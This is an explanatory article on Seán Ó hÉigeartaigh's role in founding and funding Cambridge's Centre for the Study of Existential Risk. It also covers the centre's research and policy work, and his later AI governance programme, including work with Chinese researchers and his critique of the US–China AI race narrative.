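# Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the building of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

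## How did an announced idea become a funded research centre?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was the founding Executive Director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge. He set it up with its three founders between 2013 and 2015 and led its main research projects until 2020. He now directs AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a programme on the risks and governance of advanced AI that CSER runs with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a sister centre in Cambridge. These dates come from *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), which connects researchers with government officials.

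An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. "Global catastrophic risk" is a wider term for very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity would recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but an existential one only if humanity never recovered. CSER's early grants used a third term, "extreme technological risk", for catastrophic risks from new technology. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, a University of Cambridge page for prospective donors, describes the founders' conviction that threats to the whole species need far more scientific investigation than they get.

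### An announcement without a centre

The idea came from a conversation in a taxi in Copenhagen in 2011. According to Hebden's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015), the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price was on his way to a conference dinner and happened to sit next to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who told him that he now spent much of his time trying to persuade people that AI could endanger humanity. Price later spoke to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, whose book *Our Final Century* (2003) had dealt with catastrophic risk. They arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge, and when the three met there they agreed to establish a centre. Its website went up in June 2012.

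The founders had somewhat different fears. Tallinn had told Price that in pessimistic moments he thought an AI accident was more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease. Price explained his own worry about AI with an analogy to gorillas. People are driving gorillas towards extinction without hostility, by arranging the environment to suit themselves, and a more capable machine might do the same to people. Rees put biological risks first, and under his influence CSER took on a broad range of topics early on, including synthetic biology, climate change and geoengineering as well as AI.

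In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced that a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer had come together to propose a new centre. Newspapers around the world ran the story, often featuring killer robots. In the comments on betterthanwell's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), posted on LessWrong, a web forum where existential risk is a regular subject, one reader went through 16 of the reports and found pictures from the *Terminator* films in eight and references to the films in the text of eleven. Ó hÉigeartaigh, then project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's research institute in Oxford, commented that the coverage was the result of a deliberate media campaign. He explained that CSER had published nothing because in practice it did not exist yet. It employed nobody, and the founders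 were still gathering seed money.

In the announcement, Price partly explained why the founders went public so early. He accepted that some of the ideas sounded like science fiction, and he thought this an extra danger, since real risks might go unstudied because serious people avoided the subject. Cambridge's name could make the subject respectable. The advisory board served the same purpose. The South China Morning Post counted 26 scientists who had signed on in support, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the economist Partha Dasgupta and the geneticist George Church. Price told Hebden that the founders had deliberately chosen eminent people "to counter any perception of flakiness". The founders had strong reputations, and they seem to have relied on these first in the hope that money would follow.

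CSER had to raise its own money. Ó hÉigeartaigh complained to Hebden of a common misconception that a university will fund a centre once famous people have set it up.

### A manager on loan from Oxford

Ó hÉigeartaigh trained as a biologist. At Trinity College Dublin he took a degree in human genetics, a diploma in statistics and a doctorate in genome evolution, awarded in 2012. One of his papers reported a systematic search for overlooked genes in 11 species of yeast. From September 2011 he managed an Oxford research programme on the impacts of future technology, and he acted as a kind of deputy director at FHI. In his *Curriculum Vitae* of about 2015, he credits himself with taking the institute from five full-time staff to sixteen and more than doubling its budget. That is his own account, but it explains why a philosopher trying to build a centre might want him, since he had just done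 much of the same job at FHI.

Price contacted FHI after the November announcement about applying jointly for research money, to fund both CSER's first programmes and work the two groups could do together. Hebden dates Ó hÉigeartaigh's arrival at CSER to that month, which is probably a little early, since he said in his LessWrong comment of late November that he had no official involvement. By January 2013 FHI and CSER had submitted their first joint grant application. In August 2013 Ó hÉigeartaigh announced that he would be CSER's acting manager for the next six to twelve months, under the guidance of the three founders.

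A seed donation from Tallinn made that possible. It paid for a lecture series, workshops, public outreach, and staff time for grant applications and fundraising. It also paid for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time. CSER compensated FHI for the hours he spent on Cambridge business, and FHI used the money to hire part-time staff who took over some of his duties. This was a cheap way for a centre with no research income to get an experienced manager without creating a permanent post, and the arrangement could end if the fundraising failed.

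The centre also needed a home inside the university. The Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) agreed to host it and give logistical support, while CSaP offered help with contacts in government. In October 2015, the University of Cambridge (2015) still described CSER as an initiative within CRASSH. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, gave advice and offered some of his volunteers.

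One LessWrong reader asked why the organisers did not give their own money or time instead of seeking funds. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied in *Update on establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk* by describing who did what. Price and Rees recruited academic advisers, dealt with the university, met funding bodies, wrote applications and spoke to the press. Tallinn gave the seed money and made introductions. He had also been helping to design the website, but Ó hÉigeartaigh meant to stop this because he thought it a poor use of Tallinn's time. The general email account, the slow parts of the grant applications and the bureaucracy were for "someone like me", Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote, so that the founders could make the connections he could not. He added that Price and Rees were not rich enough to fund a centre, that Tallinn was already supporting MIRI and FHI, and that money from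 respected academic funders would look more reputable than money from the organisers.

According to CSER, two more private donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, extended the seed funding. Wage worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, an organisation in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Elenowitz was managing director of an angel investment fund in New York. Their gifts were to cover a year of workshops, lectures, grant-writing and outreach, much the same activities as Tallinn's funding.

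Ó hÉigeartaigh's CV dates his appointment as Executive Director to October 2014. He kept his senior post at FHI until April 2015, and the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study for the national research assessment, lists him as a Cambridge employee only from that month. So for most of the period in which CSER raised its first substantial funding, its manager was still employed by another university.

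### The European bid

The January 2013 application, titled "A New Science of Existential Risk", went to the European Research Council (ERC), which funds academic research across Europe. Price, Rees, Bostrom and Dasgupta were to lead the project jointly. Bringing in Dasgupta, an expert on sustainability and on ethics between generations, was an early benefit of writing the bid. The grant would have paid for all of CSER's first research programme, over five years. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected to hire a full research team in spring 2014 if the bid succeeded.

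The bid passed the first two rounds but failed in the last. Ó hÉigeartaigh reported afterwards that reviewers had ranked it very highly, but he had always thought it a long shot because the applicants "were asking for a lot of money" for something that was not a traditional discipline. An application to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council that autumn was also ranked highly but not funded.

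His explanation is plausible, though it comes from a disappointed applicant. The ERC cannot have ruled out the subject entirely, because in August 2015 it gave Bostrom €2 million for a project at FHI on how to make decisions about speculative but potentially catastrophic threats, as the Oxford Martin School announced in *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015). Bostrom's project had the narrower aim of finding a better rule than the precautionary principle, and it was based at an existing institute. Reviewers had to take much more on trust with a five-year programme to found a new science at a centre that had no researchers.

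The failure delayed CSER by at least a year. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the founders reused the material in other applications, and they thought private foundations were more promising than public research councils.

### The grants of 2015

By about 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh could list four current grants in his CV, worth £3.9 million together.

| Project | Sum | Funder and term |
|---|---|---|
| Managing Extreme Technological Risks | £1.8 million | Templeton World Charity Foundation, October 2015 to September 2018 |
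| Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk | £0.8 million | Several sources, without names in the CV; two years |
| Extreme Technological Risk and the Global Environment | £0.3 million | No funder in the CV |
| Strategic Research Centre for AI Policy, jointly with Oxford | £1 million | No funder in the CV |

The largest grant is also the best documented. Templeton World Charity Foundation's record of the award, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, gives the sum as $2,744,668, which matches the £1.8 million in the CV at 2015 exchange rates. CSER credits the same foundation. The other three grants are less well documented. In *Fundraising Success*, a letter announcing money for 2019 to 2024, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes thanked many supporters, including the Blavatnik Family Foundation, the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment and the Future of Life Institute Fund.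 Some of these may have paid for the smaller projects of 2015, but the letter does not match donors to grants.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's CV lists him as co-investigator on all four grants, meaning that he shared responsibility for the research without formally heading it. The foundation names Price as director of the Templeton project. According to CSER's *Postdoctoral researcher*, an advertisement from April 2015, Price led the project funded by the second grant and Ó hÉigeartaigh managed it. A CRASSH biography from about 2018 gives him a larger role, calling him principal investigator on CSER's research projects and crediting him with securing the centre's funding. He himself claimed to have "led on" successful bids worth more than £6 million since January 2013, a total that presumably includes Oxford projects too, since it is well above the sum of the four grants.

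These accounts are compatible if we distinguish winning a grant from heading it. Funders were backing a project led by a Cambridge professor, with Rees and Dasgupta involved, and it is hard to imagine an unknown geneticist in the first years after his doctorate getting £1.8 million for this subject on his own reputation. But the founders all had other jobs, and by every account Ó hÉigeartaigh did most of the work of preparing budgets, meeting deadlines and finishing applications.

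The way project grants work limited what the money could buy. Applicants describe a piece of research, say who will lead it, and budget the salaries and expenses for a fixed number of years. The funder pays for that research for that term. It seldom pays for the people who keep a centre running, such as administrators or fundraisers, and it owes nothing once the term is over. The Templeton project, for instance, was to start with a preliminary model of what studying and managing extreme technological risk would need, try out parts of the model, and revise it based on what worked. It was to produce scientific papers and practical guidance.

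CSER sought most of its 2015 postdocs (researchers with a doctorate, on fixed-term contracts) for topics already written into the grants. CSER (2015) offered up to four places on *Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk* and listed three projects ready to start: the ethics of such risks with Dasgupta, horizon-scanning with the conservation biologist William Sutherland, and responsible innovation with Robert Doubleday of CSaP. Horizon-scanning is a structured way of asking experts which coming developments may matter before they are widely noticed. In October the centre advertised again, and CSER's *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015) tied each post to a subproject. One postdoc was to examine where cost-benefit analysis fails when the possible loss includes all future generations.

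In *Postdoctoral research positions at CSER (Cambridge, UK)*, Ó hÉigeartaigh told prospective applicants that part of that year's funding for posts was "more unconstrained", so the centre could hire someone whose project nobody there had thought of. He warned that later calls would probably be narrower. Even a single post could depend on one funder's decision. He mentioned a proposal from the year before for a postdoc to study the risks of cooling the planet with sulphate particles, which had a specialist adviser and a host group in Germany but failed to win its grant.

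The limits of this funding were clear within a year. In CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that most of the grants did not allow him to hire operations staff, and that without new money the centre's funding would end in September 2018. He also reported that the first successful grants leaned heavily towards philosophy and social science, partly because of the leaders' backgrounds and reputations. This left less money at first for biologists and computer scientists, although the centre had announced itself with warnings about engineered viruses and intelligent machines. He expected to spend the following years correcting the balance.

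## Whom did the centre hire first, and what did its research and policy work consist of?

CSER opened its first recruitment round on 22 March 2015 and gave people from any relevant discipline a month to apply. Each applicant sent a proposal of up to 1,500 words on what their skills could add, and did not have to choose one of the projects CSER had prepared. When Ó hÉigeartaigh posted the call on LessWrong, he wrote that people in some disciplines had heard much less about existential risk than those in others. He put this down partly to a "founder effect", the geneticists' term for the lasting influence of the few individuals who start a population.

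He described the search that June in a comment on *One week left for CSER researcher applications* (2015), a LessWrong notice signed "Sean OH and Ryan". He used academic job boards, wrote to the top 10 to 20 departments in the most relevant fields, and asked CSER's advisers and the other existential risk organisations to spread the word. He also asked small specialist centres in fields such as risk, foresight and international relations for names, then wrote to the people they suggested. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert forecasts, put him in touch with the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research team, and contacts there and elsewhere referred him to more centres. One chain of referrals led him to the Centre of Excellence for Biosecurity Risk Analysis in Australia, whose director he had never heard of. A very good applicant came from there, presumably Bonnie Wintle,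 whom CSER hired in that round.

He estimated that the ten best candidates came about equally from the existential risk community, from job boards and departmental emails, and from the specialist networks. He thought that everyone CSER hired was new to the subject. If he was right, an advertisement aimed only at people who already worried about existential risk would have missed most of the best candidates. But the round produced only three hires, and he was writing before the appointments were final. He wrote that there had been enough strong candidates this time, but that there could have been more, and the search had taken so much work that he did not expect to repeat it.

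S. J. Beard joined in 2016. Beard told the podcast Hear This Idea, in *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, that they had been a postdoc at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, and that the first thing they did there was apply for the longer-term job in Cambridge.

The breadth of the call worried one prospective applicant, a LessWrong reader called leplen. In an ordinary department, a postdoc works under a senior expert in the same field. If a centre has no such expert, leplen wrote, the postdoc may end up helping with other people's projects, or may have to invent a new line of work for the whole group. An older centre's publications usually give applicants some idea which of these to expect, but CSER had hardly any publications. Leplen also could not tell which department was the right one for "All the things that might possibly go wrong that would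 make us all die".

Price, who had no LessWrong account, replied through Ó hÉigeartaigh. He did not want to list the possible fields, because some applicants would have ideas that the founders had missed. He expected the postdocs to publish mainly in the journals of their home disciplines, and most of them to make their careers in those disciplines. Ó hÉigeartaigh said he would arrange supervision case by case, for instance by pairing a supervisor in Cambridge with an outside adviser, or by letting a computer scientist divide the week between CSER and a technical group. He conceded that if CSER could not find a suitable arrangement, that might be a good reason not to hire the person yet. He also offered to read half-page outlines, so that people could judge whether a full application was worth the effort.

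Leplen found the job much more attractive after this. Price's forecast was right about at least two of the early researchers. The philosopher Adrian Currie left in 2018 for a lectureship at Exeter, and Tatsuya Amano, who worked on environmental risk, won a research fellowship at the University of Queensland.

### The first team

Between September 2015 and August 2016, CSER grew from one researcher to eight. Besides Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the team that summer consisted of the following people.

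| Researcher | Joined | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Shahar Avin | September 2015 | Classifying global catastrophic risks |
| Yang Liu | October 2015 | Decision theory for advanced AI |
| Catherine Rhodes | January 2016 | Biological risk, governance of biotechnology, project management |
| Bonnie Wintle | February 2016 | Horizon-scanning |
| S. J. Beard | April 2016 | Population ethics, alternatives to cost-benefit analysis |
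| Adrian Currie | June 2016 | Extreme risk and the culture of science |
| Julius Weitzdörfer | By August 2016 | Disaster law and governance |

Avin had trained in the philosophy of science and came from Google. Liu, from Columbia University, worked on the theory of rational choice, and Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped Liu would connect academic philosophers with the related work at MIRI. Wintle had helped to develop automated horizon-scanning tools with money from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Beard worked on population ethics, the study of how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people. Currie was to examine whether the ordinary habits and incentives of science suit the long-term management of extreme risks, and whether small changes could make them more suitable.

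Four of these seven were philosophers, which reflects what the first grants had paid for. The other weakness that Ó hÉigeartaigh named in 2016 was the lack of operations staff. He had already called the post of academic project manager "our biggest bottleneck" when CSER advertised it in October 2015. Rhodes then combined project management with her own research, and by the following summer he was preparing to recruit again. He apologised to effective altruists for a year of poor communication, which he blamed on the workload.

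He planned to focus his fundraising for the coming year on operations staff, but he also valued unrestricted funding. CSER could use it to hold a workshop while a subject was topical, hire a good researcher before somebody else did, or strengthen a grant application by promising a contribution of its own.

### Money beyond September 2018

The existing grants would run out in September 2018, so Ó hÉigeartaigh made securing later funding the main goal for the next two years, ahead of further growth. The most important contribution came from the Isaac Newton Trust, which supports departments and centres of the University of Cambridge. In March 2018 it awarded £668,145 over five years towards CSER's salaries. The next largest award in the trust's *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018) was £100,000. The trust listed CSER's award under Price's name.

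This comes to about £134,000 a year, perhaps enough for two or three researchers, so it could not replace the 2015 grants on its own. But the trust usually requires recipients to find matching money elsewhere, so CSER could use the award to appeal to donors. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes later announced that philanthropists and foundations had provided the matching money. With new grants and some renewals, they expected to continue and expand the research from 2019 to 2024.

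CSER seems to have got through September 2018 without a crisis. It was still appointing people that autumn, including Luke Kemp, who took over horizon-scanning on the project funded by Templeton World Charity Foundation since 2015. A year later CSER announced three research posts with different funders. The Isaac Newton Trust paid for one until 2023, the Grantham Foundation paid for another for 36 months, and Templeton paid most of the cost of the third for 12 months. Templeton also supported a successor project, described in its *A Science of Global Risk*, which was to develop practical policy proposals as well as papers and two books. CSER therefore had funding for several more years, but its researchers still depended on fixed-term money.

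The new funding also eased the other two problems. By 2019 CSER had a programme manager, a project manager and an administrator. Its later recruits included Lauren Holt, who had a background in zoology and ecology. In early 2020 CSER reported that it had also recruited the computer scientist John Burden, who was due to start that July on a project about general AI and its risks.

### Classifying catastrophes

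One of the first group projects combined these disciplines. Avin led it, with Wintle, Weitzdörfer, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Rees and Sutherland as co-authors. They presented it at CSER's first international conference in 2016 and published it in the journal *Futures* in 2018.

Earlier researchers had mostly studied one scenario at a time, such as an asteroid impact, a pandemic or the arrival of superintelligent AI. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues tried to compare severe scenarios by analysing them along three dimensions: the critical systems a catastrophe affects, the mechanisms that spread the harm around the world, and the failures of prevention and mitigation that let it happen.

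The classification is meant to reveal weak points that different catastrophes share. A huge volcanic eruption and a new crop disease have little in common as events, and the people who study them rarely meet, but food shortages could cause a large share of the deaths in both. A country able to feed itself after a failed harvest would be safer from either. The authors argue that when several scenarios converge on the same weak point, there is a stronger case for research or policy aimed at it. The classification can also show where knowledge is missing.

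Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh point out a further advantage in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, their introduction to the special issue in which the paper appeared. Nobody has good data on events that have never happened, but researchers can look for weaknesses in the systems people depend on without first knowing which disaster will strike. However, a classification of this kind does not show a minister which risk is most likely. In the same issue, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger tried to address this with a colour-coded scale of severity and probability.

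In 2024, CSER researchers reprinted *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* in a book they edited, and credited the paper with providing a framework for much of the centre's research. CSER also drew on this line of work when Parliament asked for views on extreme risks. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, began with the centre's approach to defining and classifying such risks. Both uses came from within CSER, so they are better evidence of the framework's value to the centre than of its influence elsewhere.

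### Advice to governments

Much of what we know about CSER's policy work comes from the reports it wrote every six months for its management board, which it also released in a public version. Cambridge gave a later account in its case study for the national research assessment, in which assessors score universities partly on the effects of their research outside academia. CSER and the university both had reason to present the work favourably. Their accounts are reliable enough on who met whom, but their claims of influence need more support.

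The earliest example, a chapter on existential risk in the Government Chief Scientific Adviser's annual report for 2014, dates from before CSER had a research team. The chapter put the subject before ministers in an official publication. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh list it among the early steps at policy level but do not connect it with any decision. It may have helped CSER make contacts, since Claire Craig, who produced the report with the chief adviser Mark Walport, later wrote about government and extreme risks for CSER's special issue.

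CSER's staff regularly met senior civil servants through CSaP's policy fellowship scheme, which brings civil servants and others to Cambridge to question researchers. CSER's reports from autumn 2018, April 2019 and September 2019 describe these meetings in almost identical sentences, without names or results. In May 2019 Rhodes and a visiting researcher, Sam Weiss Evans, joined a discussion that CSaP organised with the Cabinet Office's G7 and G20 team about which new technologies need global coordination. Private conversations like these may well change officials' minds, but it is hard for outsiders to check whether they did.

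The clearest trace of the centre's work in the House of Lords is a footnote in which the Lords committee on AI cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Avin was joint lead author of this report by CSER, FHI and others on how people might use AI to cause harm. The citation shows that at least the committee's staff knew of the report, but not whether it altered a recommendation. Rhodes also contributed to three written submissions on biosecurity in 2019 for a committee with members from both Houses, though anyone with relevant expertise can send evidence to such an inquiry.

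By April 2019, CSER had reported that its researchers had advised the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then the British government's advisory body on AI. Later that year, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin and two colleagues spent a day there in a workshop on foresight, targeting and misinformation. CSER described this sort of contact as crucial if papers were to have an impact and "not just gather dust on the shelf", but it named no policy that came out of the workshop.

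The evidence that officials paid attention is somewhat better at the UN. In May 2018 researchers from CSER and CFI ran one of the four tracks of the AI for Good summit, on trust in AI, which let them choose many of the topics that delegates discussed. Ó hÉigeartaigh and three others then sent advice on the international governance of AI to the Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation. The panel received more than 150 submissions and selected theirs as one of five to highlight at an online meeting. CSER claimed only that the advice "may influence" policymakers.

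CSER and Cambridge made stronger claims about their influence in Europe. Avin and the project manager, Haydn Belfield, commented on the EU's draft ethics guidelines for AI, and CSER reported that this had helped to influence the final text. The University of Cambridge claimed "a significant influence" on the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI. The supporting document it listed was a copy of the advice, which proves only that CSER sent it. To show influence, one would have to compare the drafts with the final text or ask the officials who wrote it.

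The most specific claim that CSER's work changed a decision concerns OpenAI, which held back some of its results for a time in early 2019. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had suggested that researchers should sometimes assess the risks of a result before publishing it, and Cambridge presents OpenAI's decision as following CSER's recommendation. The timing fits, but Cambridge supported the claim with a statement from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and other organisations, rather than one from OpenAI.

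### The parliamentary group for future generations

CSER had a part in the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, although accounts of how large a part changed over time. An all-party group is an informal association of MPs and peers with no power to make law. This one began with a paper by Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, which surveyed how other countries represent the interests of people not yet born and recommended such a group for Britain. According to Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the three authors launched the group themselves in January 2018.

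In its *Six Month Report* (2018), CSER took credit for "supporting Cambridge students" in the launch, and over the following year it wrote of students its researchers had mentored. By 2020 it said that it had founded the group, and Cambridge's case study credits "CSER researchers" with creating it. The change partly reflects job titles, since Jones was a doctoral student and CSER affiliate when she worked on the paper and joined the centre's staff in October 2019. The earlier wording seems fairer to the students, but CSER's help was substantial. Its researchers supervised the paper, and the centre hosted the group's secretariat for the first year.

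The group cost only £38,000 to run from March 2019 to April 2020, according to a chapter in Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021) by Sam Hilton, one of its coordinators and a CSER affiliate. Most of the money paid for the equivalent of one full-time employee. Membership rose from 23 parliamentarians to 75, and the group held eleven events. It also helped Lord Bird, a co-founder of *The Big Issue*, with a bill to make public bodies consider future generations. CSER's researchers advised on the drafting, and Bird told Cambridge that neither his campaign nor the bill would have existed without the centre's work. Supporters introduced versions of the bill in both Houses, but it did not become law.

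Hilton's one clear success is the House of Lords' decision to set up a select committee on how Britain assesses and manages risk, as the group had requested. But the Lords made that decision during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they had an obvious reason of their own to examine the country's preparations for disaster. The group probably helped get the committee established, though it is hard to know whether the Lords would have done much the same without it.

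## How did he come to lead AI: Futures and Responsibility, and what does it do?

While CSER was hiring its first researchers, Ó hÉigeartaigh helped win a much larger grant for a second Cambridge centre. He and colleagues at CSER worked on a proposal to the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity that had called for "bold, disruptive thinking". In December 2015 Cambridge announced that the trust would give £10 million over ten years to set up CFI. Price was to direct it, with Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering, as his deputy. Three other universities joined, with Bostrom leading the work at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley.

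CFI was no richer than CSER, with £1 million a year for four universities, but its funding lasted ten years, more than three times as long as CSER's largest grant. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the Leverhulme money would let talented people expect lasting careers in research on AI's long-term effects, and he predicted at least ten new postdoc positions.

CFI also had a wider subject than the catastrophic risks CSER studied. Its core subject was the safe development of AI over the long term, but it would also study autonomous weapons, different kinds of intelligence, and the responsible development of technology. Much of its work would therefore have little to do with existential risk.

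The new centre's first priority was to find an executive director to start in October 2016, the month it opened. Ó hÉigeartaigh did not take the job. One university biography, ai@cam's *Sean O hEigeartaigh*, calls him a cofounder of CFI, while the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* says he helped to develop it.

The original ten years ended in about October 2026. By then CFI was part of a larger Cambridge body, the Institute for Technology and Humanity, and seems to have had several sources of income. The institute's 2026 staff list, *Academic staff*, includes university assistant professors in ethical design and in law and AI, a teaching professor for a master's course, and a fellow on a scheme run by UKRI, Britain's public research funder. Such posts probably do not depend on the Leverhulme grant.

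### From one centre to the other

Ó hÉigeartaigh moved from CSER to CFI over several years. He was still CSER's executive director when he gave the interview published as Vision's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). AI:FAR was already running by 2020, when he stopped leading CSER's main research projects. He then went back to managing CSER as a whole. The Centre for Science and Policy lists him as CSER's Acting Director from 2021 to 2023, and OECD's *Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh*, an undated profile probably from those years, calls him Interim Executive Director.

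He kept writing about AI during this time. In June 2023 he posted *A note of caution about recent AI risk coverage* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he writes as Sean_o_h. It received 283 points from readers, compared with 16 for his 2016 update on CSER.

By 2026 he worked mainly at CFI, as an associate director and programme director, and was a research affiliate at CSER. Because AI:FAR belongs to both centres, he could make this change without giving up his colleagues or his subject. The arrangement can confuse outsiders. SCAI's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* (2025), a speaker profile for a conference in Singapore, calls him the director of CSER in its heading but gives his post at AI:FAR in the text below.

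### A small programme with a wide remit

AI:FAR aims to understand how AI might affect society in extreme or long-lasting ways. Since nobody knows how the technology will develop, it also aims to find measures that would probably help across many possible futures, and to work with governments, companies and other groups to get policies adopted. CSER takes a similar approach to catastrophic risk in general.

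The programme's early work included a 2020 article on using AI against Covid-19, by Asaf Tzachor, Jess Whittlestone, Lalitha Sundaram and Ó hÉigeartaigh. It discussed the ethical problems of expanding a new technology quickly in an emergency. Ó hÉigeartaigh also sat on the steering committee of a group on AI and pandemics at the Global Partnership on AI, an international body. Others in the programme studied AI in defence and agriculture.

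Some of that year's work dealt with measuring progress in AI. Cremer and Whittlestone's *Canaries in Technology Mines* described milestones that could give early warning of a breakthrough. If researchers agreed in advance which achievements would matter most, governments would have a better chance of acting before the breakthrough came. The paper won the best paper award at a workshop on evaluating AI progress, though Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of the workshop's organisers. He and three co-authors also studied benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI developers compete, to find out what patterns of research and collaboration lay behind the improving scores.

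These projects were closer to what the programme does now. According to its *Research themes*, AI:FAR now works mostly on the effects of powerful general-purpose AI systems, how to evaluate them, and how to govern them and their developers.

AI:FAR is small. When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum counted 25 full-time positions in AI governance at CFI, Ó hÉigeartaigh, commenting as Sean_o_h, replied that the figure was too high for anyone interested only in work on very advanced AI. He guessed that perhaps a quarter of the positions were relevant, which would be about six people, split between AI:FAR and part of Kinds of Intelligence, another CFI programme, which tests AI systems. AI:FAR can also draw on people from CSER. Avin and Belfield, for example, took part in its early work while CSER employed them.

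The third aim is hard to pursue with so few people. Ó hÉigeartaigh has served on AI working groups at the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the Partnership on AI, and he advises governments and the UN. In his experience such groups can accomplish a great deal, but mainly when members have time to draft proposals and follow them up between meetings. Large companies employ people whose whole job is to attend the committees that write technical standards, while academics fit the same meetings around research, teaching, management and fundraising. He sees "the same faces" from universities and civil society at all these meetings, and he says they are all exhausted.

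He thinks funders are partly responsible, because they find it easier to judge one striking publication than years of committee work. This is plausible, and CSER had the same difficulty showing that its advice had changed policy. He also blames the AI companies' appeal to young researchers. People who might once have accepted an academic salary and a short contract went to work for the companies, and some donors decided that the most exciting research was happening there. He argues that universities have become less able to criticise the companies and advise governments independently as a result.

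### Working with Chinese researchers

Ó hÉigeartaigh has been interested in cooperation with China since at least 2020, when he and colleagues published a paper on cross-cultural cooperation in AI ethics. They argued that countries need to work together on many areas of AI governance while leaving room for different values and priorities, and they named mistrust as one obstacle. He now leads several AI governance projects with senior researchers in China and elsewhere. By April 2025 he was also co-chairing the international AI governance programme of the World AI Conference, a large annual event in Shanghai.

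Academics are somewhat freer than officials to cooperate across borders. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes substantial cooperation between American and Chinese researchers, and some between companies, while their governments did little together. The two countries' presidents did not make AI a topic of their summit talks until 2023.

The conference has given him a close view of Chinese policy. At the 2025 meeting, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for the global governance of AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed forum readers to its section on safety, which calls for prompt risk assessments, stricter rules for some systems than for others, and sharing information about dangers. A government can easily announce such a plan, so it does not show how strictly China will regulate its own companies. But it does show that Chinese officials want to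 be seen to take safety seriously, and it gives foreign researchers something to hold them to.

American policy has made cooperation harder. The United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute, on an export restriction list. The international network of government AI safety institutes had no Chinese members. It is also hard to judge how much Ó hÉigeartaigh's own projects have achieved, because his profiles describe his roles but name no agreement or policy change that resulted from them.

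### Is there a race with China?

In much of his recent writing, Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the belief, held by many people in Washington, that the United States and China are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that the winner could dominate the world. AGI means AI that can match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks.

He made the case in a 2025 article with Kristy Loke for the magazine The Wire China, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. A book chapter, "The most dangerous fiction", followed in 2026. That April, he, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim completed "When the chips are down", a paper on how the technology industry has used the idea of a race. Liu presented its main findings in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer.

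The evidence about China comes mostly from what its government has published and paid for. The AI+ Initiative, its main national strategy for AI, aims to spread AI through ordinary industries to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing and shrinking workforce. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which are useful to everyone and do not give a decisive victory to whoever has them first. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. Many of its influential advisers doubt that AGI is close.

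The other half of the argument is about who benefits from the story. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a huge AGI project, and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's policy suggestions to the Trump administration on AI mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of proposals ranging from new data centres to looser copyright rules.

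Companies have used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants stricter limits on chip exports so that China cannot catch up. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. This gives us reason to suspect that some companies chose their policy first and then used the race to justify it.

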